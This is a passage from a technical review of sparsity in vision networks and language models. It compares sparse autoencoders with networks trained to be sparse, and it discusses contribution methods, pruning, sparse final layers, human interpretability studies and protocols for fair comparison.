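They also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones. The top-k type recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, the top-k type recovered 99.9%, while another type recovered three of the 3,200. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't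 show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

Different random seeds can also lead to different features, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. Korznikov and colleagues point out that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance. A continuous property, such as the orientation of a curve, has no natural number of parts, so a larger dictionary may just divide it more finely. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* describes three ways an autoencoder's straight directions can represent the curved structures that such properties form. Some of the curve detectors that InceptionV1 seemed to lack may be pieces of one continuous range.

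The reconstruction error may contain whatever isn't sparse. If 32 features explain 80% of the variance, the other 20% may be dense, and the classifier may depend on it. Requiring a better reconstruction can make the code much less sparse. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), autoencoders for one layer of the vision transformer DINOv2 left about a tenth of the variance unexplained and had 552 of 6,144 features active for each image patch, more than most people could interpret. But the study's trained autoencoders reconstructed each layer better than ones with random decoders while using fewer active features, which is evidence from images that learned directions capture something random ones do not.

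### Controls for found and imposed sparsity

Researchers can separate the sparsity an autoencoder finds from the sparsity it creates by training the same kind of autoencoder on altered data or with random parts.

| Control | What it keeps | What a clear advantage for the real case suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with the same averages and correlations | How strongly channels vary together | Sparsity isn't only a product of the autoencoder |
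| Each channel's values shuffled separately across images and positions | The zeros in each channel | Features combine channels |
| Patches of pixels | The images | The layer has structure beyond the pixels |
| An untrained copy of the classifier | The images and the architecture | Training created or strengthened the structure |
| Fixed random feature directions | The real activations and dictionary size | The learned directions matter |

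For a ReLU layer, random vectors alone are too weak a baseline because they lack the layer's zeros. The shuffled channels keep those zeros and destroy only the combinations of channel values. In the untrained copy, each layer's random weights should have the same average and variance as the trained ones. Heap and colleagues found that copies made this way resembled the trained models more closely than the models' starting weights did. If the network uses batch normalisation, the copy's stored averages also need recalculating.

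The comparison should cover a range of sparsity levels, which one can do by plotting explained variance against the average number of active features for the trained layer and each control. Suppose the trained layer needs 20 active features to explain 90% of the variance, the untrained copy needs 22 and the random vectors need 200. The sparsity is then real, but most of it comes from the images and the architecture. If the untrained copy needed 150 instead, training would be the more likely source. If all three needed about 200, the autoencoder would have imposed the sparsity.

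These curves don't show whether the individual features are correct. To test that, one should repeat the training with several seeds and dictionary sizes and see which directions recur. Those that do are better supported, but judging by the artificial data, most of them will represent common patterns. A real but rare pattern may appear in only one run, so rare patterns need separate testing on images chosen to contain them.

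## Finding how few parts an ordinary network's decision depends on

A network's decision is sparse if it depends on only a few parts of a layer, even when hundreds of the layer's channels are active. Sparse autoencoders are trained to find a sparse representation, which describes everything in a layer using a few active parts. Suppose a photograph of a dog on a lawn activates channels for fur, ears, grass, leaves and a fence. The representation is dense, but if the channels for grass, leaves and fence hardly affect the score for "dog", the decision is sparse.

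A network with a sparse bottleneck bases its decision on only a few parts of that layer, but a decision can also depend on only a few parts of a dense layer. There may therefore be a short explanation of why a network recognised a dog, even if describing everything active in the layer would take much longer.

*Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures decision sparsity with the Sparse Explanation Value. In one version, this is the smallest number of features that must be reset to typical reference values to change the model's decision. If a model with 30 features refuses a loan, and resetting the number of missed payments alone reverses the decision, the value is 1. The value describes the original model exactly, but only for one case and one choice of reference.

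Sun and colleagues demonstrated their measure on tabular data, such as credit applications and criminal records, not on photographs. Changing a single pixel rarely changes a decision, and a pixel has no obvious reference value. To apply the measure to images, researchers must therefore first choose which parts to count, such as channels, patches or weights.

### Contributions of hidden units

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, count channels. Their method, CODEC, measures each hidden unit's contribution to the output, which depends on both the unit's activation and its effect on later layers. The simplest version multiplies the activation h_j by the gradient of the output y:

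contribution_j = h_j · ∂y/∂h_j

Suppose three channels have activations h₁ = 2, h₂ = 5 and h₃ = 1, and the class score is y = 3h₁ + 0h₂ − h₃. The channels contribute 6, 0 and −1 to the score of 5, so the second channel contributes nothing even though it is the most active.

This product can fail when the output saturates. If y = min(1, h₁ + h₂) and both activations are 1, a small change to either one leaves y at 1. Both gradients are zero, so both contributions are zero, although the output is not. Melander and colleagues therefore mainly use Integrated Gradients, which changes the image gradually from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the real one and adds up each unit's effect along the way:

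contribution_j = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h_j) · (∂h_j/∂α) dα

Here α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the image. In the saturated example, if both activations rise steadily from 0 to 1, each unit gets a contribution of 0.5. With the full integral, the contributions add up exactly to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. Melander and colleagues approximate the integral with ten steps.

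They applied this to ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using the score of the class the network ranked highest. They summed each channel's contributions over all positions, then calculated the Hoyer measure across channels. Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer examined and became sparser in later layers.

This may still leave too many channels for a person to read. In the attention layers of a vision transformer, for example, the Hoyer measure was about 0.1 to 0.2 higher for contributions than for activations, and sometimes exceeded 0.5. A list of 768 values scores 0.5 when about 206 of them are equal and nonzero and the rest are zero.

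Some of the sparsity in ResNet-50's early layers may also come from summing each channel's contributions over positions. Melander and colleagues found that channels in these layers with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones too. These partly cancel in the sum, so a channel that strongly affects the score in both directions can seem unimportant. Activations after a ReLU can't cancel this way because they are never negative.

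To find channels that act together, Melander and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the positive contributions. The autoencoder grouped channels into modes, which reconstructed the contributions with an average explained variance of 0.85. For each class, they chose the most correlated mode and removed its most important channels from ResNet-50. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two most correlated modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, fewer channels had to be removed when the modes were based on contributions than when they were based on activations.

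These tests matter because a unit's contribution isn't the same as the effect of removing it. In the saturated example, each unit gets credit for half the output, but removing either one alone doesn't change the output. The contributions describe the original network for one image, and their total is exact apart from the error from using ten steps. How that total is divided among the channels depends on the baseline. The modes apply to many images, but only approximately.

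### Interactions between patches

Counting patches of the image instead of channels avoids having to interpret hidden units. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives in DNNs*, describe a network's score as a sum of effects from combinations of patches. For a set S of patches, let v(S) be the score when those patches are visible and a fixed filling covers the rest. The Harsanyi interaction, a quantity from game theory, is

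I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

where |S| is the number of patches in S, and the sum runs over all subsets of S, including the empty one. I(S) is the part of the score that appears only when all the patches in S are visible together. In the following made-up example, a network scores "dog" from three patches.

| Visible patches | Score v | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Ear | 1 | 1 |
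| Nose | 2 | 2 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 |
| Ear and nose | 6 | 3 |
| Ear and grass | 1 | 0 |
| Nose and grass | 2 | 0 |
| All three | 6 | 0 |

For the ear and nose, the interaction is 6 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 3. For all three patches, it is 6 − 6 − 1 − 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 − 0 = 0. The score in each row is the sum of the interactions for all combinations of the patches visible in that row, so three non-zero interactions explain all eight scores.

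This reconstruction works for any function, and so it says nothing by itself about whether a network is simple. With n patches there are 2ⁿ combinations, and all of them could matter. Ren and colleagues prove that few combinations have large interactions if the network meets three conditions:

- Above some order, all derivatives of the output with respect to the input are zero. Very large groups of patches then have no joint effect of their own.
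- On average, the score rises as more patches become visible.
- Covering patches doesn't reduce the average score too sharply. If ū(m) is the average score with m visible patches, minus the score of the fully covered image, then ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) for every m′ below m and some constant p.

Under these conditions, the number of interactions above a fixed threshold grows at most roughly as a power of n, instead of doubling with each extra patch. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a given network meets the conditions. The last two conditions concern how the network behaves on partly covered images, which it may never have seen in training.

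This approach has difficulty with redundant evidence. If any one of ten patches is enough for the full score, the rule fits in a sentence, but all 1,023 non-empty combinations of patches have interactions as large as the score itself, with alternating signs. The first condition excludes such cases when the group of redundant patches is large. Photographs often contain redundant evidence on a smaller scale. For example, either of two wheels may be enough to identify a car.

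The interactions also depend on how one divides the image and what one uses to cover the patches. One network may process a grey filling as if it were road, while another may not. Testing every combination of ten patches requires 1,024 runs of the network, and a 14 × 14 grid has 196 patches, which give far too many combinations to test. Even a short list of patches doesn't show which patterns inside them matter, and neither does a class evidence map.

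The full set of interactions describes the original network exactly for one image and all its covered versions. Keeping only the large interactions makes the description approximate.

### Pruning a copy of the network for one image

SPADE, a method from Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*, removes weights that matter little for one image and then explains what remains. It works as follows:

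1. Make many altered copies of the image by cropping it, changing its colours and hiding random areas.
2. Run the copies through the trained network and record each layer's inputs X and outputs Y.
3. For each layer, find new weights W that minimise ‖WX − Y‖², with only a set share of them non-zero.
4. Apply an existing explanation method to the pruned network.

The original network still makes the prediction. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues suggest that pruning helps with polysemantic units, which respond to more than one concept. If a unit responds to both matchsticks and flames, and the image shows a matchstick but no flame, pruning may remove the connections for flames. They say this explanation needs more evidence.

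To test saliency maps, they trained a ResNet-50 to associate small emoji with particular wrong classes. When an emoji changed the prediction, they knew which pixels were responsible. They then measured how well each map ranked the emoji's pixels above the others, using AUC, where random ranking scores 50%. Across ten saliency methods and 111 images, SPADE raised the average AUC from 91.01% to 96.55%. The improvement was large for plain gradient maps (87.87% to 96.21%) but small for Grad-CAM combined with Guided Backpropagation (98.03% to 98.37%).

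Photographs without an emoji are a harder test, because an emoji is an unusually compact cause of a network's decision. On these photographs, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues added pixels to a blank image in order of importance and recorded the original network's confidence. A faster version of SPADE raised the average score from 44.18% to 47.20%. SPADE helped most of the explanation methods they tested, but not LIME, which covers parts of an image and fits a simple model to the results. LIME's score fell from 73.19% to 65.42%.

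They also ran a user study with 24 volunteers and 100 photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 had misclassified. Each volunteer saw a photograph with two marked regions and an artificial image designed to activate one class's output strongly. The volunteer had to choose the region that activated that output, without knowing the class.

| Answer | Original network | With SPADE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct region | 56.7% | 69.8% |
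| Other region | 20.4% | 17.8% |
| Undecided | 22.9% | 12.6% |

More than half of the improvement came from volunteers answering more often. Among those who answered, the share of correct choices rose from 73.6% to 79.9%. A choice counted as correct if it agreed with ScoreCAM's map of the original network. The study therefore shows that two kinds of explanation agreed more often, which is weaker evidence than agreement with the true cause of the network's decision.

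SPADE produces a pruned copy of the network that approximates the original for one photograph and slight variations of it. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues chose the share of weights to remove from each layer by how much the pruning improved the explanations, and used the same shares for all images, so SPADE doesn't find the smallest number of weights a decision needs. For the artificial images, they could remove at least 95% of the weights in some of the last layers. The most precise version takes about 16 minutes per image, and the fastest about three seconds.

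### A sparse last layer on frozen features

An explanation that covers all images has to simplify the network once instead of pruning it again for each photograph. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, do this by replacing only the last layer. They keep the rest of the network frozen, so the features stay the same, and fit a new linear classifier with the loss

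loss = classification error + λ · [(1 − α)/2 · ‖β‖₂² + α · ‖β‖₁]

where β contains the classifier's weights. This is the elastic net penalty that SoftCAM applies to evidence maps, here applied to weights. The L2 term helps similar features enter the classifier together. Fitting starts with a λ so high that every weight is zero. Wong and colleagues then lower λ in small steps, reusing each solution as the starting point for the next. This gives 100 classifiers with more and more features, from which a user can choose.

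The researchers chose the sparsest classifier whose validation accuracy was within five percentage points of the best. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this classifier used about 20 features per class instead of 2,048, and accuracy fell from 74.03% to 72.24%. On a dataset of ten kinds of places, accuracy fell further, from 83.30% to 77.40%.

One could also simply use the most important features of the original last layer. Wong and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by keeping only the ten largest weights for each class, then by removing only those ten.

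| ImageNet accuracy | All weights | Ten largest per class | All except those ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original last layer | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| Sparse last layer | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |

The original layer bases its decisions on many features, so a list of its ten largest weights leaves out much of what it uses. Decisions can be made with far fewer of the same frozen features, but only after fitting new weights.

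On ImageNet, about 20 features per class keep most of the accuracy, but accuracy drops sharply with about five. *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) fitted sparse layers to a slightly better ResNet-50, with an accuracy of 76.1%. With about five features per class, accuracy was 62.2% on frozen features, and the paper reports 58.0% in another comparison.

Wong and colleagues also tested whether a sparse layer helps people predict the network's behaviour. They showed participants five features that the network used for an unnamed class, along with their weights, and asked which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. Participants were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the original dense layer, while guessing would give 33.3%. The test used a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because such a network's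 features are easier to visualise. Its sparse layer had about 39 features per class. Five features are probably a much smaller share of what the original layer uses, which would explain part of the difference and also shows why a dense layer is hard to summarise.

The sparse layer can help explain the original network, but the two don't always rely on the same features. In a classifier for toxic comments, the sparse layer's features suggested that words for religions counted against toxicity. When "christianity" was added to toxic sentences that the sparse version had labelled correctly, the sparse version labelled 74.4% of them non-toxic and the original labelled 62.2% non-toxic. In photographs, adding a pattern such as a chain-link fence consistently changed the sparse version's prediction but only sometimes changed the original's. The sparse layer is a modified version of the decision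 that applies to all images but only approximates the original, so anyone who uses it to explain the original has to repeat such tests on the original.

### Choosing a few features and retraining the rest

Retraining lets a network use fewer features. *Take 5* introduces the SLDD-Model, a classifier that uses on average at most five features per class from a shared pool of 50. Norrenbrock and colleagues start from a dense network, select 50 of its features one at a time, and fit a sparse last layer to them. They then fix that layer and retrain the rest of the network so that the features adapt to the few remaining connections.

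The table shows how much of the accuracy depends on retraining. All the results are for ResNet-50, and the dense networks had ordinary training.

| | Dense | 5 of 2,048 features, frozen | 5 of 50, frozen | 5 of 50, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 76.1% | 62.2% | 44.8% | 72.8% |
| Birds (200 species) | 86.6% | 81.8% | 79.5% | 83.4% |
| Cars (196 models) | 93.2% | 90.9% | 89.3% | 91.1% |
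| Aircraft (100 variants) | 90.0% | 88.4% | 87.3% | 88.1% |

On aircraft images, limiting each class to five frozen features from a pool of 50 lowers accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points, so the ordinary network already had features that allow sparse decisions. On ImageNet, the same limit lowers accuracy by 31.3 points, and retraining recovers 28.0 of them. The retrained network's 72.8% accuracy therefore shows that a network can learn to decide using five features per class, but it doesn't show that the original network decided this way.

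Norrenbrock and colleagues can also train the dense network with a feature diversity loss, which rewards features that respond at different places in the image and gives more weight to those that are strongly active and important for the predicted class. With this loss, the retrained aircraft classifier reached 90.1% instead of 88.1%. The dense network is then no longer an ordinary one, because its features have already been shaped by the goal of a sparse decision.

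*Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023), a later version, simplifies the last layer further by allowing a feature to have only a positive, negative or neutral relation to a class. Each class still has five features on average, but a reader doesn't have to compare many different weights. Norrenbrock et al. report that the network keeps most or all of a dense model's accuracy.

QPM, from Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, gives every class the same number of features, usually five, all with a weight of 1. The class score is simply the sum of its features. A computer solves a quadratic program to choose the features and assign them to classes, maximising

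Σ_c Σ_d a_cd · w_cd · s_d − Σ_d Σ_d′ r_dd′ · s_d · s_d′ + Σ_d b_d · s_d

Here s_d is 1 if the program selects feature d, w_cd is 1 if it assigns that feature to class c, and a_cd is the correlation between the feature and the class on the training images. The first sum therefore favours features that correlate with their assigned classes. The second sum penalises pairs of features that correlate with the same classes, and the third favours features that respond in a small area. Further constraints fix the size of the pool and the number of features per class, and prevent two classes from having the same set. Norrenbrock and colleagues then retrain the features with these assignments fixed.

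The result makes classes easy to compare. In one QPM, Rottweiler and Doberman share all their features except those for the head, so only those features can make their scores differ. This comparison is exact for the retrained network's last layer and holds for every image, but it doesn't explain the dense network the features came from.

The features can be hard to name because many classes share each one. With 1,000 classes, five features per class and a pool of 50, each feature serves 100 classes on average. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) found that QPM features were polysemantic on all the datasets they tested. After training, they recorded which ReLUs inside the network were active when a feature responded, then split the feature by grouping images with similar patterns. Each class then uses only the part of the feature that fits it.

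To check the split, they trained networks on a mixture of bird and car photographs. Some features served both birds and cars, and the method separated the two in every case. On ImageNet, they used the networks to list possible classes for each photograph, making the lists long enough to include the right class 88% of the time. After the split, the lists needed to be only 66% as long, so separating the features removed some false support for other classes. Birds and cars look very different, so separating them is an easier test than most, and passing it doesn't show that each part of a feature has only one meaning.

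## Testing the explanations and comparing the two routes fairly

Both routes can produce a short list of active channels or features for an image, but the list is useful only if the network computes with those parts and a person can tell what each one responds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, that many claims of better interpretability come without a comparison to simple baselines such as random activations or single neurons.

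### Known answers and predicted edits

The most direct way to test an explanation is to use data in which the features it should find are already known, such as the digits in DigitCircle, the lesions that ophthalmologists marked, or the emoji in the SPADE experiment. An explanation can score poorly and still be right, as with the fraction bars in LaTeX-OCR. The reference answers can also be unreliable, as in SPADE's user study, which took them from another explanation method.

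Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary layer, so checking the features an autoencoder finds requires a model whose true features are known. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model of this kind in *Sparse Transformer*. For each word or word fragment, one of its layers adds up eight vectors from a fixed set of 8,192. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on these sums and gave it the correct settings, 8,192 features with eight active. It rebuilt the sums closely, with a normalised squared error of 0.038, but the average cosine similarity between each true vector and the closest direction it had learned was only 0.465. A transcoder, a similar network that predicts the layer's output from the layer's input, reached 0.709.

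The same check would work for images. One could train an autoencoder on a layer that mixes the channels of a Sparling network and see whether it recovers those channels.

To test whether the network uses a feature as the explanation claims, researchers can predict how editing the feature should change the output, then make the edit, as Gupta and colleagues did with Sparling's layer. Barez and colleagues call a set of parts necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while the rest of the network takes its values from an altered input. They note that a set is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, partly because networks have redundant pathways. Testing therefore has to include edits to groups of features as well as single ones.

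Predicting a failure nobody has seen is a harder test of an explanation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, traced how a small model trained on Python code predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One channel detects opening brackets, the model averages this signal over all the preceding text, and the size of the average indicates how deeply the list is nested. If this explanation is correct, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

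### Sparseness and human predictions

Even a feature that passes these tests may mean nothing to a person. Researchers can check this by showing people images that a unit has responded to and asking them to predict its response to new ones. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran this test on 767 randomly chosen units in nine networks, both CNNs and vision transformers.

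In each trial, an online worker saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The worker then chose which of two new images would activate the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. About 30 people judged each unit, and 76,000 responses passed the quality checks. For most networks, workers were right around 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, and less often when the examples were artificial images designed to activate the unit.

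The new images came from the extremes of each unit's activation range. When Zimmermann and colleagues took them from the 99th percentile instead, scores dropped sharply, even though such images still activate a unit more than nearly all others do. People could recognise what activates a unit most, but they had a limited understanding of its overall behaviour.

The study also tested the idea that units that rarely fire respond to something specific and are therefore easier to recognise. Zimmermann and colleagues measured sparseness as the share of a unit's feature map that is zero after a ReLU, and as the share of images on which the whole map is zero. Neither measure was meaningfully related to the human scores, and the correlation with the first was weak and not statistically significant. They also tested local contrast, which is high when activation is concentrated at one place in the map.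 Its rank correlations with the scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.14 across the convolutional networks.

These results count against the claim that, in an ordinary network, channels that fire less often are easier to interpret. They are weaker evidence about networks trained for sparsity. Roughly half the activations in ordinary ReLU layers are zero, and a relationship that is absent there could still appear in a layer a thousand times sparser. Training under a sparsity constraint may also change what the channels detect, and comparing existing channels cannot show this.

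People can answer correctly in these tests without knowing what a unit detects. For example, if they see nine weakly activating photographs of corn, they can rule out a new photograph of corn. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, compared with 83% and 80% originally. The transformer's original score was about 26 points above its baseline, while ResNet-50's was about 23 points above.

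### Equal sparsity, unequal readability

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. People studied the images that activated a feature most strongly, with heat maps showing where it was active. Some then clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph, and others described the feature in a sentence. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

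The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the last layer of six vision transformers. Two of the transformers were trained to classify labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on very large collections of images without class labels and can be used for many tasks. Every autoencoder kept exactly 38 features active at each position, but people found some autoencoders' features much easier to read than others.

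| | Score for locating features | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

A score of 50 for locating features means a click landed where activation was no higher than the image's average. People were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located worst and described least consistently. Asking people whether an explanation seems clear is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they can do with it.

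The best predictor of the differences was how concentrated the features were within an image. Colin and colleagues applied the Hoyer measure to the heat maps and averaged it for each model. These averages had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the location scores and 0.82 with the agreement between descriptions. This seems to conflict with the weak effect of local contrast in the 2023 study, though that study compared single channels rather than averages over whole models. Concentration may also matter more when people have to find a feature than when they choose between two images.

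Six models are too few to tell whether the correlation is due to concentration or to other differences between the models. It suggests that someone building a sparse CNN should limit where each channel is active as well as how many channels are active at a position. All six models are transformers, so this still needs to be tested on CNNs.

### How information slips past a constraint

A layer can meet its density target and still pass on information that isn't visible from which channels are active, for example in the size of the activations. The bound for Sparling's layer includes four bits per active value, which would be enough to identify one of 16 classes. In the bracket-counting model, a reader who knew only that the depth channel was on couldn't tell a flat list from a nested one. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, because a full explanation must account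 for the size of a feature's activation as well as when it is active.

A simple check is to replace every non-zero activation with its channel's average non-zero value and measure accuracy again. If accuracy falls, the sizes of the activations matter, and the explanation has to include what they mean. Depending on size isn't necessarily a defect, since the strength of the features also describes a galaxy in Wu's network.

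The choice of position can also carry information. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) warn of this in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, which examines methods that train two networks together. A selector picks a few parts of the input, and a predictor classifies the input from those parts alone. The selector can classify the input itself and encode the class in its choice of parts. It might pick the top left pixel for every cat and the bottom right pixel for every dog. The predictor would then be perfectly accurate, even if both pixels showed only grass.

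Jethani and colleagues therefore evaluate the selected parts with a separate predictor trained on randomly chosen parts of the inputs. This predictor has never learned to infer the label from which parts the selector chooses, so it does well only if the parts themselves contain real evidence.

The detector and predictor of a sparse CNN can also learn to encode the answer in the choice of active positions, which is why Sparling needs a small receptive field. In a class evidence map, the final average doesn't depend on where the evidence lies, so position alone can't carry the answer past that step. But a cell with a wide receptive field can still hold a decision based on the whole image. To check either design, one can train a separate classifier on images with random patches visible, then show it only the patches that the active positions cover. If it can't recognise the class, the sparse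 network was probably using something outside those patches or the choice of position itself.

Later layers can also undo a constraint that makes activations small without making them zero. An example is the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues introduced for language models in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022):

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

This multiplies each channel by its softmax share, so strong channels keep most of their value and weak ones shrink. The constraint made the models perform worse, so Elhage and colleagues followed it with a normalisation step that subtracts the mean over the channels and divides by the standard deviation. In the first row of the following four-channel example, a single channel represents a pattern, and in the second row, two channels share a pattern.

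| Input | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.88, 0.88, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

After SoLU, the shared pattern is a third as large as the single-channel pattern, measured by the square root of the sum of squares. After normalisation, both have a size of 2, and the next layer can read the shared pattern as easily as the other. Korznikov and colleagues cite SoLU as an example of soft sparsity, which can hide polysemantic units without eliminating them. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this themselves.

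In a CNN, batch normalisation or large weights after the sparse layer could amplify small values in the same way. Exact zeros are safer because later layers cannot recover a value that the sparse layer has set to zero, unless a shortcut connection bypasses the sparse layer.

### Sparse CLIP and autoencoders for CLIP

One of the few direct comparisons of the two routes uses CLIP, a pair of networks that learn to give a photograph and its caption similar vectors. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues trained such a pair from scratch with sparse vectors in *Sparse CLIP* (2026). The image encoder is ViT-L/14, a vision transformer, not a CNN. They changed only its last step, making the output 72 times wider (55,296 values instead of 768) and applying a ReLU. On average, less than 1% of the values were non-zero.

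They first tried an L1 penalty and a top-k rule in small experiments. Both made the vectors sparse from the start of training and gave lower accuracy than the plain ReLU, where sparsity developed gradually. The DigitCircle networks also needed a gradual start.

The table compares two sparse versions with a dense one trained the same way. All results are percentages. Each of the first two rows is an average over six datasets, and the last two rows show how often the correct match ranked first among all candidates.

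| | Dense | 0.66% active | 0.47% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| General image classification | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Fine-grained classification | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| ImageNet alone | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that sparsity need not reduce accuracy. That holds for the classification averages, but both sparse versions were worse at matching images with captions. The researchers suggest that the sparse vectors mostly represent the main subject of a photograph, whereas captions often mention several subjects. The wider output adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, which may account for some of the gains in classification.

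The researchers compared interpretability using Clarity, the average cosine similarity between images that activate the same feature, computed with a separate CLIP encoder. On ImageNet, the sparser of their two models scored 0.559, while two autoencoders that other researchers had released for CLIP scored 0.519 and 0.521. The baseline for the dataset was 0.485.

The difference may come partly from the models. The first of those autoencoders, from a toolkit called Prisma, was trained on an older and smaller encoder, OpenAI's ViT-B/32. It also had an average of 916 active features per image, compared with 344 for the sparser model. A feature that fires on fewer images may score higher because those images are more alike. An autoencoder trained on the dense ViT-L/14, with the same number of active features, would have been a fairer comparison. The clarity score involves no human judgement, so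 it can't show whether people would understand the features.

Qin and colleagues also count lost accuracy against the post-hoc route. Replacing ViT-B/32's activations with the Prisma autoencoder's reconstruction lowered the two classification averages from 57.5% to 56.6% and from 71.1% to 69.5%. But someone who uses an autoencoder only to explain a network can keep running the original network. They lose no accuracy, and the drop measures how much the explanation leaves out.

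Training for sparsity had a clearer advantage in naming features. Most of the sparse model's features respond to both images and text, so the word that activates a feature most strongly can serve as its label. In earlier work, autoencoders trained on ordinary CLIP vectors mostly found features that respond only to images or only to text.

### Controlled comparisons in language models

Two studies of language models control the comparison more tightly, but their results may not carry over to CNNs. Text has no feature maps or receptive fields. Each layer of these models also adds its output to a running total that bypasses the layer, so a sparse layer isn't a bottleneck. Both studies use small models and narrow kinds of text.

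Korznikov and colleagues trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. A top-k rule leaves eight of the 8,192 neurons in each sparse layer active, a density of about 0.1%. To score a neuron, another language model described the passages that activated it most, then used only that description to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Guessing would score 0.5, and each result below is an average over 100 neurons.

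| | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense model with the same prediction loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense model of the same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |

Comparison with the dense model of the same width shows that extra neurons explain only a small part of the gain. But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model to reach the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues estimated from 35 models that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. All 35 models used the same random seed, so the study doesn't show how much the scores vary between training runs.

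They also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse one of 8,192. Each sparse neuron's activity was concentrated in about 20 dense neurons, while a typical dense neuron reflected about 150 sparse ones, a pattern that superposition would produce.

The score of 0.605 is for the dense model's raw neurons, but someone taking the post-hoc route would go on to train an autoencoder on that model's activations. The study therefore shows that top-k training makes single neurons easier to describe, but not that it produces better features than the autoencoder would find. An untrained sparse model would also be a useful control, since Heap and colleagues found that features from language models with random weights often score well on such tests.

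Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead made the weights sparse. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. They also limited the activations, but less strictly, keeping a quarter of them. For each of 20 simple tasks in Python, they looked for the smallest part of a model that could still do the task, fixing everything else at its average value. These parts, called circuits, had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with a comparable loss. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has nine connections.

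Weight sparsity removes most connections by design, so a low connection count is partly a result of the constraint. Ablation gives better evidence. The circuits still worked when the rest of the model was held fixed, and removing them severely damaged performance. Again, the comparison was with the dense model's own neurons and channels, not with an autoencoder's features.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability. To connect the two routes, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small networks called bridges that translate activations between them. When they edited the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and passed the change through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. They describe these results as preliminary.

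### A protocol for convolutional networks

A fair comparison for CNNs would start with a sparse network and an unconstrained twin, then apply an autoencoder to the twin.

1. Train both networks on the same data, with the same architecture, receptive fields, augmentation and number of epochs. Only the constrained layer should differ. Use at least five random seeds for each.
2. Match their accuracy, both overall and for each class. If the sparse network is less accurate, widen its constrained layer or shrink the twin. Report the comparison at equal width too.
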